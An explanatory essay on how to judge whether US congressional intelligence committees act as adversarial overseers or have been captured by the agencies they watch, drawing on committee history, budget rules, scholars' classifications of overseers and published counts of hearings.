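# Measuring whether intelligence overseers are adversarial or captured

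## How Congress oversees secret agencies

Intelligence oversight is a legislature's review of what its country's secret agencies are doing and have done. In the United States, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence do most of this work. Their few dozen members hear secrets that almost nobody else outside the executive branch hears, which makes the committees hard to judge. From outside, a committee that fiercely challenges an agency behind closed doors can look much the same as one that critics would call "captured", meaning that it has come to serve the agency's interests instead of the public's. The public would face the same difficulty if a legislature had to oversee a secret state project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

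The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook for members of Congress, leans towards the political scientist Joel Aberbach's definition of oversight as "congressional review of the actions of federal departments, agencies, and commissions", both during a program and after it. This covers formal hearings as well as staff studies, reports that agencies must file, and informal contacts between members and officials.

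### Why Congress created the committees

For almost thirty years after the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began work in 1947, Congress left it largely alone. Subcommittees of the Armed Services and Appropriations Committees had formal charge of it. Oleszek (2004), in *A Perspective on Congress's Oversight Function*, collected members' own descriptions of how that went. Senator Leverett Saltonstall, who sat on two of the parent committees, said in 1956 that there were subjects on which he would rather not have information. Representative Albin Norblad said in 1963 that his subcommittee met once a year, for two hours, and "accomplished virtually nothing". As late as 1973 Senator John Stennis cut off a CIA director who was trying to brief him on operations abroad: "Just go ahead and do it, but I don't want to know!" (Oleszek adds that later scholarship found somewhat more oversight in these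 years than such remarks suggest.)

The arrangement broke down in 1974. The *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home, and Congress learned that the agency had worked to overthrow President Salvador Allende of Chile, despite having told members otherwise. The Vietnam War and Watergate had worn down trust in the presidency. Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan amendment, which barred spending on covert action (secret operations to influence events abroad) unless the president found the operation important to national security and reported it to the relevant committees. In 1975 each chamber set up a temporary investigative committee, led by Senator Frank Church and Representative Otis Pike, and the Church Committee uncovered assassination plots, illegal mail-opening and other abuses.

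Church called the agencies' immunity from oversight under the old system "a basic reason for the failures, inefficiencies and misdeeds of the past". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2018), many people thought the earlier subcommittees had been too close to the agencies to be objective. The permanent committees were therefore a remedy for capture from the start, though few people used that term.

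Members of Congress had proposed dedicated intelligence committees since the mid-1950s. The Senate voted 72 to 22 to create one on May 19, 1976. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative History of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* describes the committee's power over legislation and budgets as unprecedented in this field. The House created its own committee in July 1977. Both faced opposition from the intelligence agencies and from the Armed Services Committees, which stood to lose authority.

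### What the committees can do

The Senate committee's powers come from its founding resolution, reprinted with later amendments in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*. The committee has up to fifteen members. Eight come from the Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary Committees, two from each, evenly split between the parties. Overall, the majority party has one more member than the minority. The committee may hold hearings, take testimony under oath, hire staff, open investigations, and subpoena witnesses and documents. Bills concerning the CIA and the other agencies go to the committee, including those that authorize their spending. It must report to the Senate at least quarterly. Since 2004 it has also held the hearings on nominees for senior civilian intelligence posts.

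A 1980 law gives the agencies a matching duty to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant planned ones, and to report illegal activities and serious failures. How much the committees learn still depends heavily on what they think to ask. William Casey, who ran the CIA under President Reagan, told senators in the 1980s, "If you don't ask the right questions, you won't get the right answers."

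Publishing what they learn is harder. The Senate committee may release classified information if it votes that doing so would serve the public interest. If the executive branch wants the material kept secret, the committee must first notify and consult the Senate's two party leaders, inform the president and wait five days. If the president objects personally and in writing, certifying that the danger outweighs the public interest, the committee or the two leaders together can take the question to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and votes in the open. The resolution forbids any member to disclose the information alone, before or after the committee's vote, so a senator who thinks the committee is too soft on an agency may be unable to tell the public why.

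### Authorization and appropriation

Congress funds the government in two steps. An authorizing committee approves a program and sets its limits, and an appropriations committee then provides the money through a separate law. The intelligence committees control only the first step. They write an annual Intelligence Authorization Act, while the defense subcommittees of the two Appropriations Committees decide what most of the agencies receive, as a small part of the defense budget. The House intelligence committee authorizes both national and military intelligence programs, but in the Senate the Armed Services Committee authorizes the military ones.

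This gives an agency somewhere to appeal. In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, the political scientist Amy Zegart describes how officials go quietly to the appropriators when an intelligence committee threatens to cut a program. The appropriators have more than half a trillion dollars of defense spending to settle and little time for the details of a satellite. In most policy areas, the authorizing committee could see this happening and fight it on the floor. But few people are allowed to see the intelligence budget, and a member who objects in public can hardly say what they are objecting to. Lee Hamilton, a former chairman of the House committee, testified that agencies had "frequently, continually bypassed" him.

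One such dispute became partly public in 2004, when Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, then vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, announced that the committee had voted twice, with bipartisan support, to end a classified program he called wasteful, and that the Appropriations Committees had overruled it. The *New York Times* reported that the program was a satellite system that could take photographs only in daylight and clear weather, and that its cost had grown from $5 billion to $9.5 billion. Without Rockefeller's speech, an outsider who later learned of the satellite might reasonably have concluded that the intelligence committees had approved it without objection, so the survival of a bad program is weak evidence of what those committees thought of it.

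In 2004 the 9/11 Commission, the bipartisan body that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, proposed ending the split with either a single joint committee of both chambers or a committee in each chamber that held both powers. Congress has done neither. By the time of Zegart's essay, ten years after the attacks, one proposal to give the intelligence committees power over appropriations had reached a vote, and the Senate had rejected it by 73 to 24. Every senator on the Appropriations Committee voted against it except one, who also sat on the Intelligence Committee. The Senate resolved in 2004 to create an appropriations subcommittee for intelligence alone, but never set it up. A House panel of members from the intelligence and appropriations committees lasted four years.

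The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (August 2026) found that Congress still often authorizes and appropriates different amounts. The committee endorsed aligning them more closely and wrote that the need for stronger oversight "has only grown". It has a stake in this reform, which would increase its influence over the money. Opponents of fully merging the authorization and appropriation powers reply that two committees check each other, that intelligence programs are hard to separate from the military operations they support, and that concentrating power in fewer members would leave fewer people watching the agencies.

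### The help that secrecy removes

Committees that oversee farming or banking get a great deal of outside help. Farm groups give their representatives free information and reward them for acting on it, reporters investigate, and constituents complain. Oleszek writes that intelligence committees get little of this help because security rules keep the facts from the people who might provide it.

Few interest groups follow intelligence. Zegart found that only about 4 percent of the groups in a standard directory dealt with foreign policy of any kind, and intelligence attracts fewer still. Companies with money at stake can lobby openly for a fighter plane, but not for a classified satellite. Voters have little reason to take an interest in agencies whose work they seldom see, and members cannot tell them what they have done. A seat on the committee also brings nothing to a member's district,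 and the former CIA director Michael Hayden remarked that nobody "ever gets a bridge built or a road paved" that way.

The rules also limit the help available inside Congress. A House committee member quoted by Oleszek said in 2004 that "there is nobody else to help." Few staff in members' personal offices have security clearances, and none may see the intelligence budget. The Government Accountability Office, which audits most federal agencies for Congress, stayed out of the CIA for more than forty years at the insistence of the agencies and the Justice Department. A 2010 law reaffirmed its authority to audit intelligence agencies, but a directive from the head of the intelligence community the next year exempted "intelligence capabilities and activities", which covers much of what an auditor would want to see.

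Isolation may also change what the committees want. In 1996 the House committee wrote that intelligence "has no natural advocates in the public at large" and that its only potential supporters were its congressional overseers and the executive branch. On that view, the members who are supposed to scrutinize the agencies are also nearly the only ones in Congress who will defend the agencies' budgets.

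### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) gives the standard account of how outsiders contribute to oversight. It distinguishes police patrols from fire alarms. In a police patrol, such as an annual budget hearing, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative to catch violations and deter others. With fire alarms, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and organized groups inspect an agency's decisions, accuse it of breaking the law and seek a remedy. Congress then acts when somebody complains. In 2014, for instance, journalists and an inspector general reported that veterans had died while waiting for care at government hospitals, and Congress then investigated and passed legislation.

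McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress was often better off relying on alarms than on patrols. Patrols take time and mostly turn up nothing, while alarms let Congress look where someone has already found a problem. A Congress that seldom patrols may still control its agencies, so a shortage of routine hearings does not prove neglect.

That argument holds only where outsiders can notice problems. If thousands of patients, employees and reporters can see into a hospital system, a long period without complaints is some evidence that nothing has gone badly wrong. Most people who might complain about a secret program do not know that it exists, and those who do know risk their careers or worse by speaking, so a lack of complaints is very little evidence that the program is free of serious problems.

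Loch Johnson's *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (2003) applied the distinction to intelligence and found that patrols had been the norm since 1975, with varying enthusiasm, largely because alarms were so rare. He counted four alarms, the first being the newspaper stories of 1974 that led to the Church Committee. In 1986 a Middle Eastern newspaper exposed the Iran-contra affair, in which White House staff used money from secret arms sales to Iran to fund rebels in Nicaragua. The third alarm combined an intelligence failure in Somalia in 1993 with the exposure in 1994 of Aldrich Ames, a Russian spy inside the CIA, and led to a commission. The fourth was September 11. Johnson estimated that these alarms produced about three years of intense investigation out of twenty-eight. All four came after the damage was done, and none came through the organized channels that McCubbins and Schwartz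 had in mind.

Most oversight therefore depends on patrols, which have few staff. *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* (Federation of American Scientists, 2013) publicized a staff account from about twenty years earlier. The account put the full-time budget staff of all the relevant committees in both chambers at about a dozen, for programs worth billions of dollars and employing tens of thousands of people. It said new projects got close attention, while the great majority of continuing programs went "unscrutinized". The staffing figure is old, but the imbalance between the number of staff and the size of the programs is inherent in the work.

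### Judging closed work by its traces

The think tank CNAS's *Intelligence Oversight Priorities for the 116th Congress* (2019) notes that the intelligence committees work largely in classified settings, through hearings, briefings, investigations, reports and letters, and that even other members of Congress may have a limited understanding of how effective the committees are. Outsiders have to rely on public information about how many hearings a committee holds, which bills it passes, what its members ask in open session, which reports it declassifies, and who joins and leaves.

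These traces miss a good deal of oversight. Oleszek points out that oversight is hard to count in any field because much of it happens in meetings held for some other purpose. Zegart adds that no data set includes staff members' phone calls and e-mails. She also describes anticipatory oversight, in which officials drop a plan because they expect a committee to object. Some in the agencies call this "the threat of the green felt table", after the furniture of the hearing room. It may be a committee's strongest influence, but from outside it looks like no oversight. A year with little visible oversight could therefore mean either that the agency fears its overseers or that they never object.

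In the best-known judgment on the committees, the 9/11 Commission in 2004 called congressional oversight of intelligence and counterterrorism "dysfunctional" and wrote that the committees "lack the power, influence, and sustained capability" that the task requires. The Commission had interviewed many members of both parties and their staff, and reported widespread dissatisfaction. Their opinions deserve weight because they had seen the committees' closed work, but opinions give a later observer no way to tell whether oversight has improved. In 2018 the Congressional Research Service asked whether oversight was still dysfunctional and "What criteria would so indicate?", a question that anyone trying to measure oversight has to answer.

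The Commission also criticized the committees mainly for being weak, which is different from being captured. Its model for a stronger committee was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the American nuclear program from 1946 and was considered by many to be one of the most powerful committees in Congress. The Joint Committee had expert members, worked across party lines and had real influence over policy. Congress abolished it in 1977, in part because a committee that helped to shape atomic policy seemed to have a conflict of interest in overseeing the agency that carried it out.

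## What "captured" and "adversarial" oversight mean

A weak committee and a captured one may both let an agency do as it likes, but they need different remedies. More staff and firmer control of the budget would help a weak committee, whose members want to challenge the agency but lack the means. These reforms would do little for a captured committee, whose members do not want to challenge the agency and might use the added resources to support it.

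Oversight is captured when the overseers serve the interests of the agency they watch instead of the public's. The idea comes from the study of regulation, where scholars have long argued that regulators can end up serving the industries they regulate. In intelligence, the agency corresponds to the industry and the committee to the regulator.

Oversight is adversarial when the overseers test an agency's claims independently and penalize the agency when those claims fail. The penalty might be a smaller budget, a rejected nominee, a damaging report or a new legal limit. An overseer who cannot penalize the agency can only advise it. The CIA's review of *When Should State Secrets Stay Secret?*, by the political scientist Genevieve Lester, notes that she defines accountability as requiring the supervisor to have authority over the supervised and a right to sanction them.

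An adversarial overseer can still support the agency's mission. A senator can think the CIA indispensable and insist on seeing the documents behind its claims. Scrutiny can also be real even if its motive is petty. A senior staff member told Johnson that Richard Shelby "didn't do much" in his early days on the Senate committee. Then the CIA director, George Tenet, failed to invite Shelby to the ceremony that named the agency's headquarters after George H. W. Bush, and Shelby began to pursue oversight aggressively.

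Many committees are neither captured nor adversarial, so it helps to distinguish effort from independence. Effort is how much overseeing a committee does, whatever its purpose. Independence is how far its judgments can depart from the agency's wishes. A committee can score high on effort and low on independence if its members attend every briefing, tour the facilities, and then defend the agency's budget line by line. Such a committee may even annoy the agency. Van Wagenen's *Review of Congressional Oversight* reports that some intelligence officials have called congressional oversight "intrusive" and "meddling". Members could draw that complaint by constantly requesting information, even if they accepted every answer they got.

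Researchers have often conflated the two dimensions. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, observes that most studies of oversight look at a single activity, usually hearings, and often implicitly assume that the relationship between Congress and the executive is adversarial. Under that assumption, more hearings mean more challenge to the executive, but a count of hearings by itself measures only effort, not independence.

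### Johnson's four roles and Smist's two styles

The best-known classification of intelligence overseers comes from Loch Johnson, a political scientist who has worked on the staff of both the Senate and House intelligence committees. In *The Church Committee Investigation of 1975*, Johnson (2008) divides members since 1975 into ostriches, cheerleaders, lemon-suckers (elsewhere he calls them "skeptics") and guardians. The examples below are from Johnson's book *Spy Watching*, as selected by Slick (2018) in *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes*, a review by a former CIA officer. The last two columns place each role on the two dimensions.

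| Role | Behavior | Example | Effort | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrich | Leaves intelligence to the executive branch and avoids knowing | Barry Goldwater, in his early years | Low | Untested, because the member forms few judgments |
| Cheerleader | Praises the agencies, explains their value and supports their budgets | Newt Gingrich | Low or high | Low |
| Lemon-sucker | Finds fault with intelligence operations consistently | Daniel Patrick Moynihan | Low or high | High, but the verdict hardly depends on the evidence |
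| Guardian | Supports the agencies while persistently examining their budgets and operations | Lee Hamilton | High | High |

Only the cheerleader resembles a captured overseer, and only the guardian reliably provides adversarial oversight. Surprisingly, lemon-suckers do not. Moynihan, for example, called for the abolition of the CIA, so he was clearly not serving it. But a member who condemns every operation does little to help the public tell bad operations from good ones, and gives the agency little reason to improve, since he would condemn it even if it behaved better.

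Johnson thinks that most members have been cheerleaders. In *Our elected guardians have been asleep*, Johnson (2006) says that guardians are the rarest type because the role takes time away from getting re-elected.

Members also change roles. Edward Boland, the first chairman of the House committee, began as a cheerleader who wanted to shield the agencies from intrusive monitoring. He became a guardian, and later a lemon-sucker who sponsored a ban on spending for the Reagan administration's covert programs in Central America. Johnson attributes the early part of this change to pressure to act from two junior members, Les Aspin and Roman Mazzoli, and the later part to Boland's clashes with the CIA director, William Casey. A classification of the committee based on Boland's first year as chairman would soon have been wrong.

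An older distinction classifies styles of oversight instead of individual members. Smist (1994), in *Congress Oversees the United States Intelligence Community*, drew on interviews with senators, representatives and executive officials to contrast "institutional" oversight, which is conservative and supportive, with "investigative" oversight, which is radical and questioning. The Pike Committee of 1975–76 was investigative. Before the House suppressed its final report, the committee got Secretary of State Henry Kissinger to admit that presidents controlled covert actions. That admission undid the doctrine of "plausible deniability", under which a president could disown an exposed operation.

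Johnson describes the same pair as routine and scandal-driven hearings. Together, the two descriptions imply that routine oversight is friendly and only scandal brings hard questions. That may be roughly right as history, but defining routine oversight as supportive makes it impossible to test whether a particular committee's routine work was independent.

### Four conditions that resemble capture

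An agency that gets what it wants from a committee may have captured it, or the committee may be inattentive, loyal to the president's party, honestly persuaded or badly informed.

Neglect is the most common of these. When Senator John Stennis told CIA director James Schlesinger in 1973 that he did not want to know about operations abroad, he gave the agency as much freedom as any captured overseer could have. But Schlesinger was trying to give him a full account, so the CIA was not steering him away from the facts. The case is still hard to classify, because a senator who believes that secret agencies should operate outside normal supervision has already adopted a view that suits them. Richard Russell, who dominated Senate oversight of the CIA in its early years, is harder to describe as merely neglectful. *Crossing the Rubicon* (Corey 2014), a master's thesis on the Senate committee, recounts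 that Russell thought well of the agency and for years fought off other senators who wanted a share in overseeing it. A neglectful overseer would not have made that effort on the agency's behalf.

Party loyalty produces a similar silence some of the time, since committees tend to pay less attention to the executive branch when their own party holds the White House (Reynolds and Maehr 2023, *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era*). A change of president can therefore help separate the two explanations, because a captured overseer should stay friendly to the agency while a partisan should change sides. Johnson describes Porter Goss, a Republican and former CIA officer who chaired the House committee, as shifting from critic to advocate when George W. Bush succeeded Bill Clinton. That shift looks partisan, but Goss had criticized the Clinton administration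 for neglecting intelligence, a complaint the agencies would have welcomed. A better test would be how often he criticized the agencies themselves under each president. The evidence on this is mixed, since Johnson also credits Goss's committee with hard-hitting reports.

Honest agreement is the hardest explanation to rule out. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush nominated Robert Gates, a career intelligence officer, to run the CIA. Republicans supported him largely out of loyalty to the president, but David Boren, the Democrat who chaired the Senate committee, also backed him strongly. Boren may have concluded that Gates was the best candidate, or he may have grown too close to the agency. Johnson counts Boren among the committee's strong chairmen and reports that Gates went on to repair relations with Congress, which suggests that Boren chose on merit but doesn't settle the question. Research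 on regulation has the same problem. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, note that researchers have shown for generations that official decisions match an industry's wishes, but few could rule out that the industry's interest and the public's coincided. Agreement is better evidence of independent judgment when the overseer could have discovered that the agency was wrong and would have said so.

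Finally, overseers may stay quiet because someone has kept the facts from them. Hamilton, Johnson's model guardian, chaired the House committee from 1985 to 1987, while White House staff were secretly funding the Nicaraguan rebels in defiance of Boland's ban. When rumors reached the intelligence committees, the staff who ran the operation denied them to the committees' leaders in person. Hamilton believed the denials, so while the deception lasted, he appeared to outsiders to have no objection.

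How overseers respond once they learn the truth is more revealing. William Casey gave the Senate committee the impression that the CIA had not mined Nicaragua's harbors. When Goldwater, then the committee's chairman, found out that it had, he was furious and watched the agency more closely afterward. A captured chairman would have looked for excuses. Johnson concludes from the Iran-contra denials that overseers should put officials under oath and still check the rumors. Committees that have been misled before and still take officials at their word are harder to describe as victims.

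### What it would take to prove capture

People who study business regulation have argued about capture for longer, and some of them think their field has alleged it too easily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture as a process, or its result, in which regulation is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's interests, through the industry's intent and action. From this definition they derive three things that anyone alleging capture should show.

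1. A stated model of the public interest, specific enough that evidence or argument could show it to be mistaken.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the special interest.
3. Action by the special interest, with the intent to bring about the shift, that was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The third requirement excludes much of the usual evidence. An industry may benefit from a rule by accident, or because a rule that serves the public also serves the industry. A motive is not enough either. Carpenter and Moss give the example of neighbors who hear a father and son quarrel bitterly a few days before the father is murdered. The quarrel is a reason for the police to investigate the son, but not grounds to convict him.

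Carpenter and Moss set a strict standard for proving capture, and they reject even a letter that scholars have quoted for decades as proof. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Olney wrote that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", though the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He predicted that as the commission aged, it would come to see things the railroads' way. Carpenter and Moss reply that the letter proves only that one interested observer predicted capture. By the same reasoning, a leaked memo in which an intelligence official called a committee "friendly" would be evidence of what the official expected, but would not establish what the committee had done.

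Carpenter and Moss concede that such a strict standard will miss some real cases, but they think false accusations are currently the more common error. Of their American examples, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business until Congress abolished it, comes closest to meeting all three requirements, but proof of the airlines' intent and action "remains elusive". The board's proceedings were far more open than those of an intelligence committee.

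They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off with it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or replaced entirely. An intelligence committee that goes easy on an agency's budget but still deters it from breaking the law would be weakly captured. Abolishing a committee might be an improvement if it mainly reassured the public about conduct it had never examined, because people would then know that nobody was checking.

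An outsider studying a secret committee can sometimes establish a model of the public interest. The law professor Engstrom (2013) warns that any claim of capture depends on such a model, and that people disagree about what the public interest is. Writing in the online magazine ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the laws that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That works well when the question is whether an agency broke the law. If a committee had known about the secret funding of the Nicaraguan rebels and let it continue, it would have failed a standard that Congress had written into law. But no statute specifies how much a spy satellite should cost or how much risk a covert operation should carry, and an outsider who proposed a standard would need secret facts to apply it.

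A shift in policy is harder to establish. The natural method is to compare what a committee used to demand with what it now accepts, but closed hearings hide most of both. Public votes and declassified reports reveal part of the change, and that part is sometimes misleading. For example, the satellite program that Senator Rockefeller criticized in 2004 survived although his committee had voted twice to end it. Investigations can fill in the rest, often years later.

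It is almost always impossible to prove action and intent while the events are under way. The proof would have to come from inside the agency, such as evidence of a plan to win over a chairman or of selective briefings, together with signs that they worked. Outsiders can see that a former overseer has taken a job with an intelligence contractor, but that shows only a possible motive. The law also requires agencies to keep the committees informed, so a generous briefing may be an attempt to win over overseers or may simply be compliance.

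The third requirement also raises a difficulty with what some writers on regulation call "cultural" capture, in which regulators who deal constantly with an industry begin to think as it does, perhaps without noticing. Carpenter and Moss accept the idea but still ask for proof that the industry deliberately caused the change. Members of an intelligence committee could come to serve an agency instead of the public without anyone planning it, after years in which nearly everyone they were allowed to talk to about the agency's work belonged to it. The public would lose just as much as if the agency had planned it. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Rules on gifts and jobs might stop a deliberate campaign of influence, but unplanned capture calls for other sources of information.

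An outsider assessing a sitting committee, then, can sometimes meet the first requirement, but can rarely meet more than part of the second and almost never the third. Anyone who claims that such a committee is captured should say how probable they think that is.

### Should overseers be partners?

Many people who know intelligence oversight well regard supporting an agency as part of a committee's job, although so far such support has appeared here mainly as a warning sign. Aberbach, whose definition of oversight the Congressional Research Service favors, found in 1990 that "most oversight takes place in a general advocacy context". Members typically sit on committees whose programs they believe in, and they examine those programs to make them work. Similarly, MacDonald and McGrath (2016) found that when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, committees aimed their oversight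 at ideological allies, apparently for constructive purposes. Sympathy for an agency doesn't prove capture, because much of Congress is sympathetic to the programs it oversees.

Hamilton says overseers should be both "partners and critics". Zegart reached a related view by interviewing more than eighty current and former intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff. They broadly agreed that good oversight has four roles: keeping the agencies within the law, setting priorities and matching money to them, examining and improving existing programs, and informing the public about the vital part that secret agencies play in national security. Legislators and their staff put more stress on the law, while intelligence officials put more on public support.

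On this view, a committee that never defended the agencies, which have few other advocates, would be failing at part of its job. Officials may also be franker with overseers they trust, and Corey warns that politically driven oversight can damage that trust.

The choice between these views can reverse a committee's score. Corey graded the Senate committee's open hearings on cyber matters from 2003 to 2013, using "public advocacy" as one of his four measures of effectiveness. The committee scored well on that measure and poorly on giving the agencies strategic guidance. A researcher looking for capture could count the same supportive remarks against the committee.

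The objection to the case for partnership is that the usual kind of oversight may not be enough for intelligence. Aberbach studied domestic policy, where outsiders can complain if a committee favors a program too much. If an intelligence committee is too lenient, almost nobody else can make up for it. Lester (2015) also argues in *When Should State Secrets Stay Secret?* that stronger oversight mechanisms have increased secrecy in American intelligence because they reinforce an internal system of security. If so, a committee can become a better-informed partner while the public learns less.

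When a committee tells the public that a secret program is lawful and useful, most people have no way to check. Its advocacy is therefore also useful only to the extent that it would have said otherwise about a bad program. After September 11 the two intelligence committees largely rallied behind the agencies in the fight against terrorism. Johnson calls this support laudable but only part of an overseer's duty. One writer he cites was harsher, describing the relationship as "a mutual admiration society".

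Trust is a weaker argument than it looks, because overseers who were willing to trust believed the Iran-contra denials. The role Hamilton describes is less open to these objections than a purely supportive one, since it also requires criticism. The public should worry about a partnership that the overseers could not bring themselves to end, and warm words in an open hearing show little about whether they are independent enough to end it.

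### Why strong and absent oversight look alike

Even a complete record of what a committee said and did would omit anticipatory oversight, in which agencies hold back because they expect the committee to object.

Suppose that officials are considering ten covert operations, and that an independent committee would object to four of them. If the officials know this committee well and expect it to find out about the four and oppose them, they will drop those and present the other six, which the committee will examine and approve. If the committee is captured, the officials will present all ten, and it will approve them all. Both committees will have approved everything they saw, with no recorded quarrels with the agency. The difference is the four operations that officials abandoned under the independent committee, which are recorded only in the memories and files of the people who abandoned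 them.

Visible conflict therefore does not rise steadily with a committee's strength. A captured committee has no fights with its agency, and a strong one whose wishes are well known may have few. Clashes are most likely between these extremes, when officials misjudge what the members will tolerate or think the possible gain is worth the risk. A new chairman may bring a burst of disputes simply because nobody yet knows the limits.

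Which kind of quiet is more likely depends on the committee's record. Officials will restrain themselves only if they believe that the committee would discover a forbidden operation and punish them for it. A committee that has cut a program or forced out an official has given them reason to believe this, so a quiet year afterward could well reflect caution in the agency. Decades of quiet with no such episode are harder to attribute to caution. The best evidence would be agency records of plans that officials shelved because of the committee, or testimony from the people who shelved them, but outsiders rarely obtain either in time to inform their judgment of the committee.

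Fear of a committee can also lead officials to hide what they are doing. When Congress restricted covert action in Nicaragua, members of the White House staff set up a private organization, outside the intelligence agencies, to continue the policy where the committees would not see it.

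## Counting hearings

Hearings are the easiest part of oversight for outsiders to count, because Congress publishes lists of them, with dates and titles, going back decades. The count gives some indication of effort, since a committee that rarely meets cannot be examining much. For the intelligence committees, however, even the basic numbers differ from one tally to the next.

### Intelligence compared with other fields

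Zegart counted the hearings of fifteen House and Senate committees in 1985, 1990, 1995, 2000 and 2005, using Congress's published daily digest of its proceedings. The intelligence committees held the fewest in all but one of those years. Her 2005 figures for four House committees show the size of the gap.

| House committee | Hearings in 2005 |
|---|---|
| Foreign Affairs | 104 |
| Oversight and Government Reform | 91 |
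| Energy and Commerce | 77 |
| Intelligence | 23 |

The intelligence figure includes classified hearings, so leaving out closed hearings doesn't explain the gap. Zegart found a similar gap in the number of bills the committees considered. Nearly every official, legislator and staff member she interviewed thought that intelligence oversight was bad and getting worse. In her book *Eyes on Spies*, she concludes that Congress oversees intelligence much less than it oversees other policy areas, and that the fault lies with Congress as an institution more than with particular parties or people.

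The ranking covers only five of twenty-one years and compares raw totals, although the committees differ greatly in size. The House Intelligence Committee has only about twenty members, who can attend a limited number of sessions, so adjusting for size would narrow the gap. None of the other thirteen committees works mainly in secret. The ranking leaves out the Armed Services Committees, which also handle classified programs and would have been a closer comparison.

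### Why members might hold few hearings

Zegart's explanation is that overseeing intelligence wins no votes. In a 2010 article subtitled "The Electoral Disconnection", she and Julie Quinn argued that members of Congress spend their time on subjects that voters and organized groups will reward, and that few of either reward work on intelligence. The subtitle refers to David Mayhew's 1974 book *The Electoral Connection*, which explained how Congress works by its members' desire for re-election.

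Zegart supports this by comparing intelligence and foreign policy with domestic policy. In the twenty years before she wrote, voters never named foreign policy as the most important issue in a presidential election, and they ranked it last in 1996 and 2000. Only seven of the hundred largest campaign contributors over a similar period had any connection to foreign policy. Geography also matters, because no state depends on intelligence the way Iowa depends on farming. James Harlan and Tom Harkin represented Iowa in the Senate in different centuries and for different parties, but both had to learn about farming and serve on the Agriculture Committee. Zegart added in an interview with the political science site Good Authority that intelligence is so complicated that it takes a great deal of time, which legislators have least of all.

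If this explanation is right, a low count is a sign of neglect. Members who skip intelligence work because it brings no votes would skip it whether they admired the CIA or despised it. The explanation also applies to both parties, so the count would stay low after an election changes which party is in charge.

However, Zegart's own numbers suggest that voter indifference isn't the only explanation. House Foreign Affairs held more hearings in 2005 than either of the two domestic committees in the table, although few voters choose a candidate on foreign policy. This is probably because the public can see its members at work. A representative who questions an ambassador in public gets a video clip and perhaps a newspaper story, even if few constituents care about the country, while one who asks a better question in a closed session gets no publicity. Secrecy may therefore discourage intelligence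 hearings more than voters' indifference to the subject does.

### The Lugar Center's index

The Lugar Center, a Washington policy organization founded by former senator Richard Lugar, keeps an index that sorts each congressional committee's hearings by type and grades most committees. The table below combines the Center's figures for the Senate committee with those in its *House Committee on Intelligence (Permanent Select)*. Each row covers one two-year Congress. "Investigative" is the Center's category for hearings that look into possible failures or misconduct rather than policy and legislation.

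| Congress | Senate, all hearings | Senate, investigative | House, all hearings | House, investigative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | 98 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2011–12 | 82 | 0 | 25 | 1 |
| 2013–14 | 107 | 0 | 27 | 1 |
| 2015–16 | 121 | 0 | 26 | 0 |
| 2017–18 | 146 | 4 | 19 | 0 |
| 2019–20 | 91 | 0 | 24 | 10 |
| 2021–22 | 94 | 0 | – | – |
| Average | 105.6 | 0.6 | 20.8 | 2.0 |

(The House series ends with 2019–20, and its figures for that Congress are nearly complete.)

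In 2019–20 the Senate committee closed 85 of its 91 hearings to the public. Its open hearings are mostly unclassified testimony about threats to the country and confirmation hearings. The Center declines to grade the committee because so many of its hearings are closed. That seems right, because a grade based on the six public hearings would mostly measure how often the committee had a nominee to confirm.

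A count of investigative hearings is evidence about independence only if it is limited to investigations of the agency in question. The two large increases in the investigative columns came from serious investigations, but their main subjects were a foreign government and a president, not an intelligence agency. All four of the Senate's investigative hearings in 2017–18 came from its inquiry into Russian interference in the 2016 election, and they covered Russian intelligence activities, the American government's response and the conduct of social media companies. The House figure rose to ten in the Congress when the committee led the impeachment inquiry into President Trump.

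### Why the tallies disagree

Zegart found 23 House hearings in 2005, while the Lugar Center's House average is 20.8 per two-year Congress. At its 2005 pace, the House committee would have held 46 hearings in a Congress, more than twice the Center's average. Zegart also cites a count by Johnson in which the two committees averaged fewer than two public hearings a year from 1975 to 1990. Quoting one of these figures without its definition could make the committees seem busy or almost idle.

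Some of the difference may be real, since the tallies cover different years, but much of it probably comes from what each source lists. Zegart's total included classified hearings that appeared in the daily digest. The Lugar Center's House figures contain four hearings of any kind for 2009–10, when the United States was fighting two wars. It is more likely that closed sessions went unlisted, or appeared under another name, than that the committee nearly stopped meeting.

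Comparing the two chambers also suggests a problem with the records. The House holds more oversight hearings than the Senate in Congress as a whole, but in the Lugar Center's figures for intelligence, the Senate holds five times as many as the House. The Center concludes that the House committee is far less active, which may be partly true, but the same pattern would appear if the two committees held similar numbers of closed sessions and listed them differently.

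Closed hearings are hard to classify because outsiders can't see what happened in them. The Lugar Center presumes that many closed House hearings concern policy or legislation, and notes that they are often titled only "Ongoing intelligence activities". If members used such a hearing to confront a CIA director over an illegal program, the center would probably count it as policy work. The count of investigative hearings can therefore include only investigations that the committee chose to make public.

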